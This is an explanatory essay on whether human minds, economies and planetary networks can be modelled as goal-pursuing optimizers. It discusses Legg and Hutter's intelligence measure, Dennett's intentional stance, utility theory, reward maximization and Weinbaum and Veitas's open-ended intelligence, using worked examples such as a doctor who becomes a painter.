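# Whether human minds and collective systems can be modelled as pursuing goals

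## What it means to model a mind or a society as pursuing goals

A goal-directed model predicts what a system will do by assuming that it picks actions that serve some goal, given what it believes. People routinely apply such models to one another. When they see a man hurrying toward a station with a suitcase, they assume he wants to catch a train. Economists and computer scientists have given the idea a mathematical form. Much theory about intelligence goes further and treats intelligent systems as pursuing goals by nature and, in the limit, as maximizing a single numerical score. Theorists disagree about how well this fits human minds, which keep revising what they want, and about whether it fits societies, markets or the global network of people and machines.

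Suppose a woman trains as a doctor, practises for some years, then quits and takes up painting. Her friends can explain any single month of her life by the goal she had at the time. They have more trouble naming one goal she pursued throughout, unless they choose something as vague as "a good life", which nobody could have used to predict that she would take up painting. In the world economy, grain moves from places with a surplus to places without one, and mines dig more copper when it runs short. Each household and firm has its own plans, but nobody plans the whole. When commentators talk of what "the economy wants", it is not obvious that such talk predicts anything that the plans of the households and firms would not.

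### Preferences, utilities and a change of career

A goal is an outcome that a system acts to bring about. Most agents have several goals and must trade them off, so theorists work with preferences, which rank outcomes, and utility functions, which give each outcome a number that is higher the more the agent prefers it. An agent often cannot be sure what an action will lead to, so the textbook agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. To calculate an action's expected utility, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

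Suppose the doctor assigns a utility of 10 to a life as a painter who sells her work, 6 to a settled career in medicine, and 1 to a life as a painter who sells nothing. At twenty-five she puts her chance of selling at 40 per cent. Painting then has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6, and medicine has 6, so she stays at the hospital. Ten years later, a gallery has taken some of her paintings, and she puts the chance at 60 per cent. Her three utilities are the same, but the expected utility of painting is now 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4, so she quits.

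A change of course is not in itself evidence against the model, because new information can produce one while the utility function stays fixed. But she might also have quit medicine because she had come to care about different things, and would now rather paint and sell nothing than practise. In that case a model with one fixed utility function is wrong, and its defender must either let the function change or look for a deeper one that stayed the same. The two cases can look identical from the outside, which is much of why the question is hard.

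An optimizer, in a loose sense that suits both people and societies, is a system whose behaviour an observer can predict well by assuming that it raises some utility function as far as its abilities allow. Such a system can pursue a goal without achieving it, as a chess player does when she tries to win but loses.

### Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence

The best-known attempt to define intelligence in terms of goals comes from two computer scientists, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They began by surveying some 70 informal definitions, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), they identified the recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with an environment, it is related to success at some objective, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different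 objectives and environments. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they summarized these features in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

The sentence is based on a loop in which the agent sends actions to the environment, and the environment sends back observations and a reward, a number that indicates how good the agent's current situation is. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can. Legg and Hutter chose reward because a built-in goal would tie the agent to one task, and a goal explained in words would require an agent that understands language. Animal trainers solve the same problem with treats. In a narrow sense, a dog's goal is always the treat, but what it has to do to get the treat can be almost anything.

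One illustration is a game with two 50-cent coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, a guess of one head is right half the time and earns an average of 50 cents a round, while a guess of none or two is right a quarter of the time and earns 25. So the player should always guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and switch guesses, changing its behaviour in pursuit of the same goal.

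To turn the loop into a measure of general intelligence, Legg and Hutter add up an agent's performance over every environment that a computer could simulate, on condition that the total reward on offer in any one of them never exceeds 1:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent, μ is one environment out of the set E, and V is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect there. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The agent's score is therefore its success across all environments, with simpler ones counting for more. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that only played chess, gets a very low score. A crude learner that only remembers which action led to reward after which observation does better, because it can collect a little reward in many environments.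 AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's, gets the highest score, but no computer can run it. K can't be computed exactly either, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* acknowledges that the measure is not suited to evaluating real agents directly.

The definition therefore describes an ideal, without specifying how close any actual person comes to it. It also measures how well agents achieve goals set by the environment's rewards, which doesn't show that intelligent things have goals of their own. Legg and Hutter accept that an agent might be intelligent in some abstract way without having any objective, but argue that such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), which builds on their work, calls it debatable whether intelligence requires goals.

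The doctor presents a further difficulty, because nobody gives her a score at the end of each day. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) point out in *Open Ended Intelligence* that an environment does not really give rewards; some of its states are merely more favourable than others, relative to goals the agent already has. The experimenter decides what counts as winning in the coin game, but in a human life something in the person has to decide it, which again raises the question of where her goals come from. For the world economy, even the loop between agent and environment is hard to draw, since it is unclear what would count as the economy's observations or where it stops and its environment begins.

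### Goals inside, goals as if, and goals of selection

The sentence "this system pursues a goal" can make three separate claims, and arguments in this field often slide from one to another.

Modelling a mind or a society as pursuing goals may mean saying that it has a represented goal, an inner state that stands for an outcome and guides what the system does. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes such states as controlling rational behaviour and combining with one another. A runner who wants to run the Boston marathon and also wants to avoid injury can form the composite goal of running it uninjured. If she then learns that regular stretching prevents injuries, she starts to stretch. Responding to new knowledge in this way separates a goal from a habit or a reflex such as blinking.

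*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) sets a similar but stricter test. A system is an "optimizer" in this sense only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Nobody can tell from behaviour alone whether a system meets this definition. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in but is not an optimizer, because the search for a way to do that was carried out by its designer.

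Saying that a mind or a society pursues a goal may mean only that it behaves as if it had one. Hubinger and colleagues note that any system can be credited with the objective of doing exactly what it does, so even a bottle cap can be said to have the goal of behaving like a bottle cap. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) extends the point to everything that turns inputs into outputs. Usually several goals fit the same behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of a tennis player, who may be trying to win the match, to win it by a certain margin, or to win it within a certain time. A spectator who watches one quick, lopsided victory cannot tell which. An as-if goal is worth attributing only when it helps to predict what the system will do next.

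The remaining claim is that some process selected the system because it, or its ancestors, did well by some standard. Human evolution is the clearest case in which such a standard differs from the goals that people actually have. Roughly, natural selection favours organisms that leave more copies of their genes. People inherit a drive for sex because ancestors who had it left more descendants, and the drive still works in a couple who use contraception. The couple want sex and, for now, no baby. Hardly anyone wants to make their own genes more common in the population. The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* explains this by quoting the psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who say that natural selection cannot tailor behaviour to an individual's particular situation. Selection left people with taste buds that favour calories, and those taste buds do not start to favour lettuce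 when calories become plentiful.

The claim that human beings maximize their genetic fitness is roughly right about what selection favoured, but it is false about what most people have in mind and predicts behaviour poorly where contraception is available. Hubinger and colleagues, who use evolution in the same way, warn that their analogy does not hold up under intense scrutiny. They also give a hypothetical case that is easier to check. A program is trained to find its way through mazes in which every door is red, and is rewarded for reaching doors. It may learn to look for doors or for red things, and either would produce the same behaviour in the training mazes. Only a maze with blue doors and some other red object can separate the two, much as contraception separated sex from reproduction.

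Some theorists root goals in self-maintenance instead. *A Matter of Time* (2026) treats the most basic biological goal-directedness as the tendency of a living organization to compensate for disturbances and keep itself going, and contrasts this with a target that a designer assigns to a machine. The account doesn't require thoughts, which makes it attractive for modelling ecosystems and other collective systems. It does not help much with the doctor, because she could have kept herself alive in either career.

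Separating these claims changes how both opening cases look. The doctor plainly has represented goals, but it is an open question whether they form a stable whole. A finance ministry may write down a growth target, but that target belongs to the ministry, not to the world economy. Bankruptcy removes firms that lose money, so it selects for solvency among firms, but it does not select among world economies because there is only one. The as-if claim still applies to the economy, and its usefulness depends on how well it predicts.

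### What counts as an adequate model

If every system's behaviour fits some goal, a fit means little until the modeller specifies the model's purpose, the period it should cover, and the models it should outperform. A goal-directed model is an adequate approximation when it predicts new behaviour better than rival models of similar complexity, over a stated period and range of situations.

The detail a model of someone's goals needs depends on its purpose. A hospital drawing up next month's rota needs to know only that a doctor intends to turn up, but that would not help a biographer explain why she left.

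The length of the observation period can reverse a judgment about how well an agent pursues a goal. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points in every round with one that spends 80 rounds exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent has 90 points and the explorer has 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900. An observer who stopped watching at round 80 would have judged the explorer to be a very poor maximizer. The doctor's years in medicine may have been exploration of this kind, or she may have been pursuing a different goal that she later dropped, and a record that ends on the day she resigns is not enough to tell which.

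Comparing a model with its rivals guards against favouring one that fits past behaviour only because it is complicated. Legg and Hutter give an example from intelligence tests. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone answers 10, but a fourth-degree polynomial also fits all four numbers and gives 58 next. Similarly, a utility function with enough clauses can reproduce everything a person has done so far and still be useless for predicting what they will do next. The rivals can be simple. One for the doctor is the rule that people do this week what they did last week, and one for an economy is to extend the trend line.

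*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* concludes from such difficulties that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the term describes only how well a formal model fits a system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* also holds that the choice of reference point is arbitrary. Both arguments are plausible while the purpose, the period and the rival model are left open. But once an observer has fixed all three, whether the goal-directed model predicts better than the rival is a question of fact that the observer can get wrong.

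### The dispute of 2015

The debate over whether minds and planetary systems can be modelled as pursuing goals took its present form in *Superintelligence* (2015), an essay by the AI researcher Goertzel. It reviewed a book of the same name by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, along with the collected writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both had warned that a very capable machine with a badly chosen goal could destroy humanity. On Goertzel's reading, both pictured intelligent systems as maximizers of reward. He contrasted this view with a paper by David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels, who regard intelligence as a process that forms agents and goals in the first place, and call it open-ended intelligence.

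In a 2015 essay, Goertzel sided with Weinbaum and Veitas, with some reservations. He had defined intelligence in 1993 as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, and he still found that definition useful for building machines. But he wrote that a person's goals "shift constantly over time" and have only limited influence on what the person does. In 2017, Goertzel and Monroe argued in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* that problem-solving and goal-achievement capture only part of what is interesting about people, dolphins and crows. The 2015 essay does grant that goals and optimization go some way toward explaining intelligence on the human scale. Goertzel was more doubtful about a "global brain" of people and machines, and asked whether goals and utility functions were the right concepts for it. He quoted Weinbaum's comparison of humanity to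 an embryo, still far from being a unified individual.

That unevenness allows more than two positions. One is that people are roughly optimizers, and that a fairly stable utility function can explain why they change course. Weinbaum and Veitas hold that intelligence is open-ended and that goals are secondary, formed and discarded along the way. One can also accept the model for people but reject it for planetary systems, because a large group of goal-pursuers need not have a goal as a group.

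## The case that human minds are roughly optimizers

Defenders of this view hold that most of what a person does comes from fairly stable preferences, and that people act on those preferences about as well as their information, time and attention allow. The view can be true even if people never calculate expected utilities, as long as assuming that they do predicts their behaviour better than any other practical method.

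### Predicting people from their beliefs and desires

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. An observer taking the physical stance applies the laws of physics to the thing's make-up, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. An observer taking the design stance assumes that the thing will work as designed. For example, anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. An observer taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

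An observer who takes the intentional stance assumes that people know the facts that bear on their interests, if they have had a chance to learn them, and that they want the usual things, such as survival, food, comfort and freedom from pain. False beliefs and bizarre desires need a special explanation. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and assumes less when a person turns out to be forgetful or confused.

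To show how much this achieves, Dennett imagined a prediction contest between a human and a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle. Both watch a Mrs. Gardner take a phone call from someone who is bringing the boss home to dinner within the hour, and she asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that within the hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian has to trace an enormous number of physical events to reach the same prediction, including the car braking five miles away to avoid a collision, so the human's success looks like magic to him.

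Dennett's Martian may predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as she orders 500 shares of General Motors, but he overlooks a real pattern if he doesn't see that a different broker making different movements would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett concludes that observers are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it works is an objective fact.

A critic can say that a lectern wants to stay where it is, just as one can say that a bottle cap has a goal. Dennett replies that this adds no predictive power, whereas the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what people will do. A sceptic might still match some of his examples with the cruder rule that people who phone to say they are on their way home usually turn up. But that rule doesn't predict that they will bring the wine they were asked to buy, and it would need a new clause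 for every errand. An observer who reasons from beliefs and desires can predict how someone will respond even to a request that nobody has made before.

Dennett admits that the stance is imprecise. In chess it narrows the legal moves to perhaps half a dozen sensible ones, and it can't predict exactly what a trader will buy. When people deceive themselves, he thinks there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs and desires they have. The stance also has some success with clams and thermostats, but their behaviour only loosely constrains the interpretation. A thermostat that seems to want a warm room would seem to want a full water tank if someone connected it to a different sensor and switch. If it also had eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, fewer such reinterpretations would fit. Dennett thinks people have so many connections to the world that the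 possibility of a rival interpretation fitting equally well is practically negligible.

All this supports attributing goals to people over an evening or a working day. Goals can also be attributed over longer periods, even when nobody knows what a person ultimately wants. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that some intermediate aims serve almost any final goal. His human example is filing a tax return, since trouble with the authorities would interfere with most plans. The doctor's friends could have predicted that she would keep paying her taxes, even though they may not have predicted that she would take up painting.

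### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem

Predictions of this kind rely on goals but don't require putting numbers on them. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, worked out when an observer can turn preferences into numbers, called utilities. Their theorem has four conditions, or axioms, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates with an apple, a banana and some chocolate.

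Completeness requires that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone can be indifferent between an apple and a banana, but can't lack a view on how they compare. Theorists have also developed versions of the theory without this axiom. Transitivity requires that someone who prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate also prefers an apple to chocolate.

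The other two axioms concern gambles. Suppose one coin flip gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and another, with the same odds, gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Independence requires that anyone who prefers apples to bananas also prefers the first flip, whatever the odds. Continuity requires that if someone prefers apples to bananas and bananas to chocolate, there are some odds at which she is indifferent between the first flip and a banana for certain.

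The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every option, including gambles, exactly as she does. Suppose the doctor ranks success as a painter first, medicine second and failure as a painter third. If success has a utility of 1 and failure 0, the utility of medicine is her break-even point, the chance of success at which she would be indifferent between painting and medicine. If that chance is five in nine, or about 56 per cent, medicine has a utility of 5/9. The utilities of 10, 6 and 1 that she had earlier express the same preferences on another scale, as Fahrenheit and Celsius express the same temperatures. She quit once her estimated chance of selling rose above the break-even point.

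The theorem requires only that her choices match such numbers, not that she has them in her head. It also does not show that people satisfy the axioms, and experimenters have repeatedly found choices that violate them. Defenders therefore need a reason to expect that people will come close to satisfying the axioms.

### The money pump

The standard reason to think human minds are roughly optimizers is that inconsistent preferences cost money. Suppose a traveller prefers a week in Rome to a week in Oslo, Oslo to Lisbon, and Lisbon to Rome. She holds a ticket to Rome. A dealer offers to exchange it for a ticket to Lisbon if she pays €5, and she accepts because she prefers Lisbon. She then pays another €5 to exchange Lisbon for Oslo, and another €5 to exchange Oslo for Rome. She now has the ticket she started with and is €15 poorer, and after 20 such rounds she would be €300 poorer.

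The pump works only if each preference is worth at least €5 to her, her preferences stay the same, and the dealer knows what they are. She must also take each offer without thinking about the next. A traveller who looks ahead knows that if she accepted the Oslo ticket, she would then exchange it for Rome, and she prefers Lisbon to Rome. So she pays €5 for Lisbon, refuses Oslo, and loses nothing more. A dealer who keeps coming back after refusals can exploit some far-sighted customers too, but the argument must then also assume that the dealer is this persistent.

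Even with these assumptions, the money pump argument supports only transitivity, and the other axioms need separate arguments. It also shows that people can lose money by having cyclic preferences, not that they don't have them. The defender adds that people learn. Someone who notices that she has paid three times to end up with what she started with will probably stop, and a firm that traded this way would lose its capital to its rivals. This reply is plausible for repeated financial trades but weaker for major life decisions. Nobody will offer to swap the doctor's career back and forth for a fee, and she won't make the choice often enough to learn from it.

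### Whether reward is enough

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), by four researchers at the AI company DeepMind, makes a bolder claim. It proposes that the abilities of people and animals, such as seeing, planning, remembering and cooperating, can all be understood as serving the maximization of reward, instead of each needing its own explanation. Hunger, for example, is a simple signal, but to keep it down, a squirrel in a forest has to recognize good nuts, plan where to hide them, remember where they are, and bluff other squirrels about the location.

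Silver and colleagues claim that abilities arise as by-products of pursuing something else, and that almost any reward would do in a rich enough environment. An agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles might end up studying tides, persuading people to help, and founding a corporation. This is a stronger claim than saying that some reward could produce each ability, which is trivial because a trainer who wants grammatical sentences can reward them.

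Silver and colleagues' best evidence is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given only at the end of the game. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and had struggled to combine them. AlphaZero learned all of these together and found new opening sequences. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that such examples are far narrower than the natural world, and they don't guarantee how quickly an agent would learn there. Some more recent support concerns people. *Reward is enough for social learning* (2025) reports that key strategies for learning from others can emerge when individuals learn which social features lead to reward.

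TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) dismissed the hypothesis as so vague that it is almost meaningless, since Silver and colleagues mostly observe that known solutions are consistent with it. Glukhov's *Reward is not enough* (2022) denied that reward maximization explains knowledge, perception, language or most of the other abilities Silver and colleagues list. A forum post, also called *Reward Is Not Enough*, describes a case where a single reward signal works poorly. The brain of a young bird learning to sing rewards it more the better its song sounds, but the bird also decides how to divide its time between singing and foraging. A beginner sings badly and gets little reward for practising, so it has a reason to forage just when it most needs to practise.

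Vamplew, Smith and colleagues gave the most detailed reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). They accept that maximizing one number could produce knowledge, learning and imitation, but deny that people or animals have one number to maximize. Evolution may have selected only for reproductive success, but it produced organisms that pursue food, water, company and sex separately. An animal has to respond to pain immediately but can go hungry for hours or days. Brain chemistry doesn't offer an obvious candidate for the single signal either. The brain releases dopamine when a reward is better than expected and not when it was fully expected, so dopamine tracks prediction errors rather than total reward.

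Silver and colleagues say that one reward can combine several objectives by weighting them. Suppose a woman can choose between three jobs. The first scores 10 for income and 0 for family life, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 on both. If the weights add up to 1 and are equal, the jobs score 5, 5 and 4. If they are unequal, one of the first two jobs scores more than 5 and the third still scores 4. No such weighting ranks the third job first, though many people would take it. A utility function that multiplies the two scores would rank it first, with 16 against 0 and 0. The example therefore counts against adding up rewards with fixed weights, but she may still have a utility function of another form.

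Vamplew and colleagues find something like a common currency in a region at the front of the brain that registers the value of different options. But the relative values of those options change. Food is worth more to a hungry animal, and water to a thirsty one. A defender of the optimizer model can add hunger to the utility function, so that the value of a meal depends on how recently someone ate. This barely weakens the model's predictions, because an observer can find out when that was. But if the defender has to add a new variable each time a person's tastes change, the function keeps growing and predicts less and less.

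A utility function can rank whole histories, but an agent that learns from moment to moment needs a reward that depends only on its latest experience. Bowling and colleagues identify a fifth axiom, beyond the first four, that such a reward requires. Putting the same experience before two possible futures may shrink the difference in their value, by a factor that depends on that experience, but must never reverse it. Someone who wants soup after a walk in the snow and ice cream after a run in the heat breaks this axiom, unless her latest experience includes whether she is cold. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a single reward cannot represent values that a person regards as incomparable, as some people regard happiness and justice.

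The claim that people maximize a reward is also hard to test, because nobody has written down a person's reward as programmers did for AlphaZero. If people do maximize one, evolution shaped the signal, and *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) notes that it is not obvious on what basis the body generates it. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) argues more generally that internal rewards can explain observations but cannot be measured directly. Reward maximization is a well-tested way to build some abilities. Its success with machines makes it a reasonable guess about how animals learn, but is much weaker evidence that one fixed reward explains a human life.

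### Several goals and little time

A defender can concede most of this and still call people rough optimizers. In the moderate version of the view, a person trades off several goals, has little time to think, and does many things by habit.

O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014), in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, describe the mind as having two modes. While choosing a goal, people weigh costs and benefits carefully, sometimes so carefully that they put off the choice. Once they have committed to a goal, progress toward it becomes rewarding, which is why someone can spend an entire flight playing solitaire. O'Reilly and colleagues think this makes sense, because a person who reconsidered at every step would finish nothing. They began from anecdotes like this one, though they also built a computer model of the brain areas involved. They warn that calling every cause of behaviour a goal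 explains nothing, and they allow that not everything people do is goal-driven.

Limited thinking time changes what it means to choose well. Silver and colleagues give the example of an agent that is attacked by a lion while deciding whether to run. In the 1950s the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon proposed that people usually satisfice, meaning they set a standard and take the first option that meets it.

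Suppose a man is looking for a flat. He scores flats from 0 to 100, all scores are equally likely, and each viewing takes effort that he values at 2 points. His best policy is to take the first flat that scores 80 or more. If he has found one that scores exactly 80, another viewing gives him a one-in-five chance of finding a better one, by 10 points on average, so his expected gain is 2 points, which only matches the effort. With this policy he views five flats on average and ends up with one that scores about 90, or 80 after subtracting the effort. If he viewed 20 flats and took the best, he could expect a score of about 95, but only 55 after subtracting the effort.

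Simon offered satisficing as an alternative to maximizing, because real people seldom know the range of flats on the market or how to calculate the ideal standard for accepting one. Others have since treated satisficing as a form of optimization. In the resource-rational account developed by the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, people use mental shortcuts that make good use of limited thinking time, and some apparent errors come from shortcuts that work well overall. Habits fit the same pattern. A driver who turns toward the office on a Saturday has made a mistake, but the habit saves him from planning the route every working day. He doesn't have to work out in advance which shortcuts are useful, because learning and evolution can do some of the selecting.

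A theorist who estimates the burden of thinking only after seeing the behaviour can excuse any foolish choice by supposing that thinking harder would have taken too much time or effort. But if the burden is known beforehand, the account makes predictions that could fail. For example, if each viewing takes 8 points off the flat-hunter's total instead of 2, his standard should fall from 80 to 60. If it stays at 80, he is not making the best use of his time.

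Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues ran a test of this kind in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2018). People who estimate a quantity tend to start from an initial number and move too little away from it, which psychologists usually count as a bias. If the bias comes from saving time, people should move further when errors are penalized more heavily and less far when time is. In two experiments participants did both, whether they had produced the initial number themselves or been given it. The result counts against the charge that the account is empty, at least for short tasks in which the experimenters set the penalties. No one has set a penalty for the time the doctor spends deciding what to do with her life, so the account is much easier to adjust to fit whatever she chooses.

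### Evolved drives and deliberate plans

The moderate version also needs an explanation of where several goals would come from, and evolution provides one. In Read the Sequences' *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people carry out evolved adaptations and do not aim at reproductive success, as contraception illustrates. He compares an adaptation to a screwdriver, which was designed to turn screws but will not reshape itself to fit a different one.

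This rules out one simple goal, genetic fitness, and suggests that some behaviour is closer to a fixed routine than to a plan. But Yudkowsky also writes that a taste bud makes a person want more of a certain food, and the person then works out how to get it. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* quotes a similar example, in which evolution instilled hunger rather than the specific act of opening a fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese, which the hungry person worked out. Someone who models people as optimizers can therefore argue that they optimize when they search for means, and accept that their ends are a collection of drives that evolution never fitted together.

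People can also object to their own drives. Yudkowsky likes chocolate, wishes it were less harmful, and would accept a change either in the chocolate or in his own biochemistry. An optimizer with one fixed goal would normally have reason to protect that goal, because it is more likely to achieve the goal if it keeps wanting it. Bostrom makes this argument about advanced machines, but concedes that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, and suggests that this may often be because they don't know precisely what those goals are. If he is right, the doctor may have discovered at thirty-five that she had always wanted to paint, and one utility function could still account for both careers. But a defender of the model would have to say what she would have done differently if the wish to paint had been new, or this explanation is only a way of saving the model.

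## The case that intelligence is open-ended and not at bottom about goals

Weinbaum and Veitas argue that before a person or an animal can pursue a goal, it has to become a distinct individual and come to see something as a problem. They count this earlier process as intelligence too, and call it open-ended because nothing fixes in advance where it will lead. They don't deny that people pursue goals, but they think a theory that starts with goals leaves out how those goals became possible.

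### What the goal-based definition leaves out

Weinbaum and Veitas criticise Legg and Hutter's goal-based definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter start with a finished environment and a finished agent, which already has a boundary, some ability to calculate and a goal. The agent can discover how the environment behaves and act on it, but only in ways that the environment's rules already allowed. Weinbaum and Veitas object that agents don't appear ready-made, and that something had to separate the agent from its surroundings and give it a point of view from which some outcomes are better than others.

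Setting a goal means posing a problem, so the definition covers how well an agent solves its problems but not how it came to have them. When the doctor was applying to medical school, she had a clear problem, and her exam results showed how well she was solving it. Years later, she was restless at the hospital without knowing why, and nobody could have graded her progress because she had not yet worked out what she was trying to do.

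A defender of the goal-based view might give the agent one goal that includes all others. Weinbaum and Veitas call this absurd, because anything the agent does to advance some goals will set back others. If a doctor spends an hour painting, she has an hour less for her patients. She has to prefer some goals to others before she can act intelligently, and they think that forming that preference can itself take intelligence.

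They also complain that the definition excludes environments with other intelligent agents, whose goals may take shape only as they interact. For example, two acquaintances might start making furniture together at weekends and find a year later that they are running a business neither of them planned. This complaint goes too far, because Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer could simulate, and a computer can simulate a partner who learns and changes. Their definition does leave out changes in the agent's own standard of success, since the reward defines success throughout.

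### Individuation, from an argument to a market price

Weinbaum and Veitas take the term individuation from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon. Simondon started from the process by which individuals form, and treated an individual as a fairly stable phase of that process. People usually assume that individuals exist first and that things then happen to them.

Weinbaum and Veitas give the example of an argument between two people. One may suddenly see the other's point, or they may find that they disagree more deeply than they thought and come to blows. Each point they settle becomes part of a position they will support together in future, so the pair begins to have an identity of its own, although the remaining disagreements could still break it up. Weinbaum and Veitas say that nobody can infer the outcome beforehand, either from what each person believes or from earlier arguments. This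 claim is stronger than the example supports, since a friend who knows both people could often make a good guess.

Weinbaum and Veitas think of each new individual as the solution to a problem that becomes visible only afterwards. Eyes, wings, courts and money all seem, in retrospect, to have developed to solve some problem, but it would have been very hard to say what they were for while they were forming. Evolution produced living things in this way without a goal, and Weinbaum and Veitas think it deserves to be called general intelligence more than anything else does.

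The process can start by chance, because in any network some members affect one another more than they affect the rest. If each exchange makes another more likely, these members form a cluster that increasingly stands out from the rest of the network, much as connections between brain cells strengthen when the cells fire together. The members come to regulate one another's behaviour while each remains distinct, which Weinbaum and Veitas call coordination.

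Members of a group can coordinate by changing whom they deal with. In a group with several languages, people soon give up on those they can't understand and talk more to those who share their language. If nobody speaks it, they look for someone whose language is similar. The group sorts itself into clusters, though nobody set out to divide it. Members can also change what they do, like two people carrying a sofa downstairs who adjust to each other's pace. No stable pattern develops between them unless each responds to the other.

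Values can form in the same way. When several vendors in a large market sell the same product, buyers and sellers at different stalls may at first agree on very different prices. As news of these bargains spreads, the differences shrink or disappear. Weinbaum and Veitas add that the price never settles permanently, because supply and demand keep changing.

But both examples depend on goals from the start. People look for those who speak their language because they want to be understood, and prices converge because buyers want to pay less and sellers want to earn more. Nobody aimed at the resulting price, but it came from people pursuing aims they already had. Weinbaum and Veitas can answer that individuals at each level formed from simpler ones below, so a shopper's wants also have a history that runs back through her organs and cells. That may be true, but it puts the stage without goals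 far in the past, perhaps before she was born, and a theorist can accept it and still model the adult shopper as pursuing goals.

Weinbaum and Veitas's idea of fluid identity applies more directly to adults. They borrow from the enactive approach to the mind, which the biologist Francisco Varela helped to found. Enactive theorists describe a living thing as a network of processes that sustain one another, as the heart and lungs do, and take its most basic value to be keeping that network going. Weinbaum and Veitas reply that the network can gain and lose parts gradually, so that each version closely resembles the last but later versions have little in common with the first. A football club that replaces two or three players every season changes like this. The doctor may too, if she keeps most of her habits, friends and opinions from one year to the next but hardly any over twenty years.

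A goal-directed model could then fit her well in each year but badly over the whole period. Weinbaum and Veitas think that most individuals have fluid identities, and that identities that seem fixed are often just changing very slowly. How long one goal-directed model of a person will last depends on how quickly that person's values drift, which psychologists can measure but Weinbaum and Veitas don't.

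### The formula

For a group P of interacting agents at time t, Weinbaum and Veitas express the amount of open-ended intelligence as

$$Int_t(P) = \mathcal{F}(I_t(P), OC_t(P))$$

I stands for integration, which measures how strongly the agents' states depend on one another. It equals the sum of the uncertainties about each agent taken separately, minus the uncertainty about the whole group. OC stands for operational complexity, which the paper describes as the number of distinct behaviours the group can show.

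Suppose four people have dinner together every night, and each speaks French on half the nights and English on the other half. A waiter who considers them separately needs four yes-or-no answers, one per person, to learn who is speaking which language. If they choose independently, he still needs four answers for the whole table, so integration is 4 − 4 = 0. If all four always speak the same language, he needs only one answer, so integration is 4 − 1 = 3. If they are two couples, and each couple shares a language but chooses it independently of the other couple, he needs two answers, so integration is 4 − 2 = 2.

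Weinbaum and Veitas consider both extremes unintelligent because, in their view, intelligence requires a balance of integration and complexity. Four independent diners do nothing as a group, and four who always match have almost no variety. The two couples come closer to that balance.

But Weinbaum and Veitas never specify the function F, which would have to say how much complexity is worth giving up for more integration. Without it, the formula can't rank a group that gains one and loses the other. Their account of operational complexity is also inconsistent. In the main text, they say that it is highest when all the agents are independent. In an appendix, they define it by dividing the group into two parts in every possible way and measuring how much the state of one part reveals about the other. They average the results for divisions of the same size and add up the averages. For the dinner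 table, this gives:

| Who speaks what | Possible combinations | Integration | Operational complexity, by the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four choose independently | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Two couples, each with a shared language | 4 | 2 | about 2.3 |
| All four always match | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The independent diners have the most combinations but score zero in the last column, because one diner's language can't be used to infer anyone else's. The appendix measure is arguably better than the one described in the main text, because it already favours the mixed arrangement.

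Weinbaum and Veitas also acknowledge that the formula doesn't show whether influence runs in both directions and leaves out what a signal means to its receiver. They think this omission may be acceptable for brain cells but not for people making decisions. The formula therefore describes what a measure of open-ended intelligence should depend on, but nobody could use it to calculate how much of that intelligence the doctor has.

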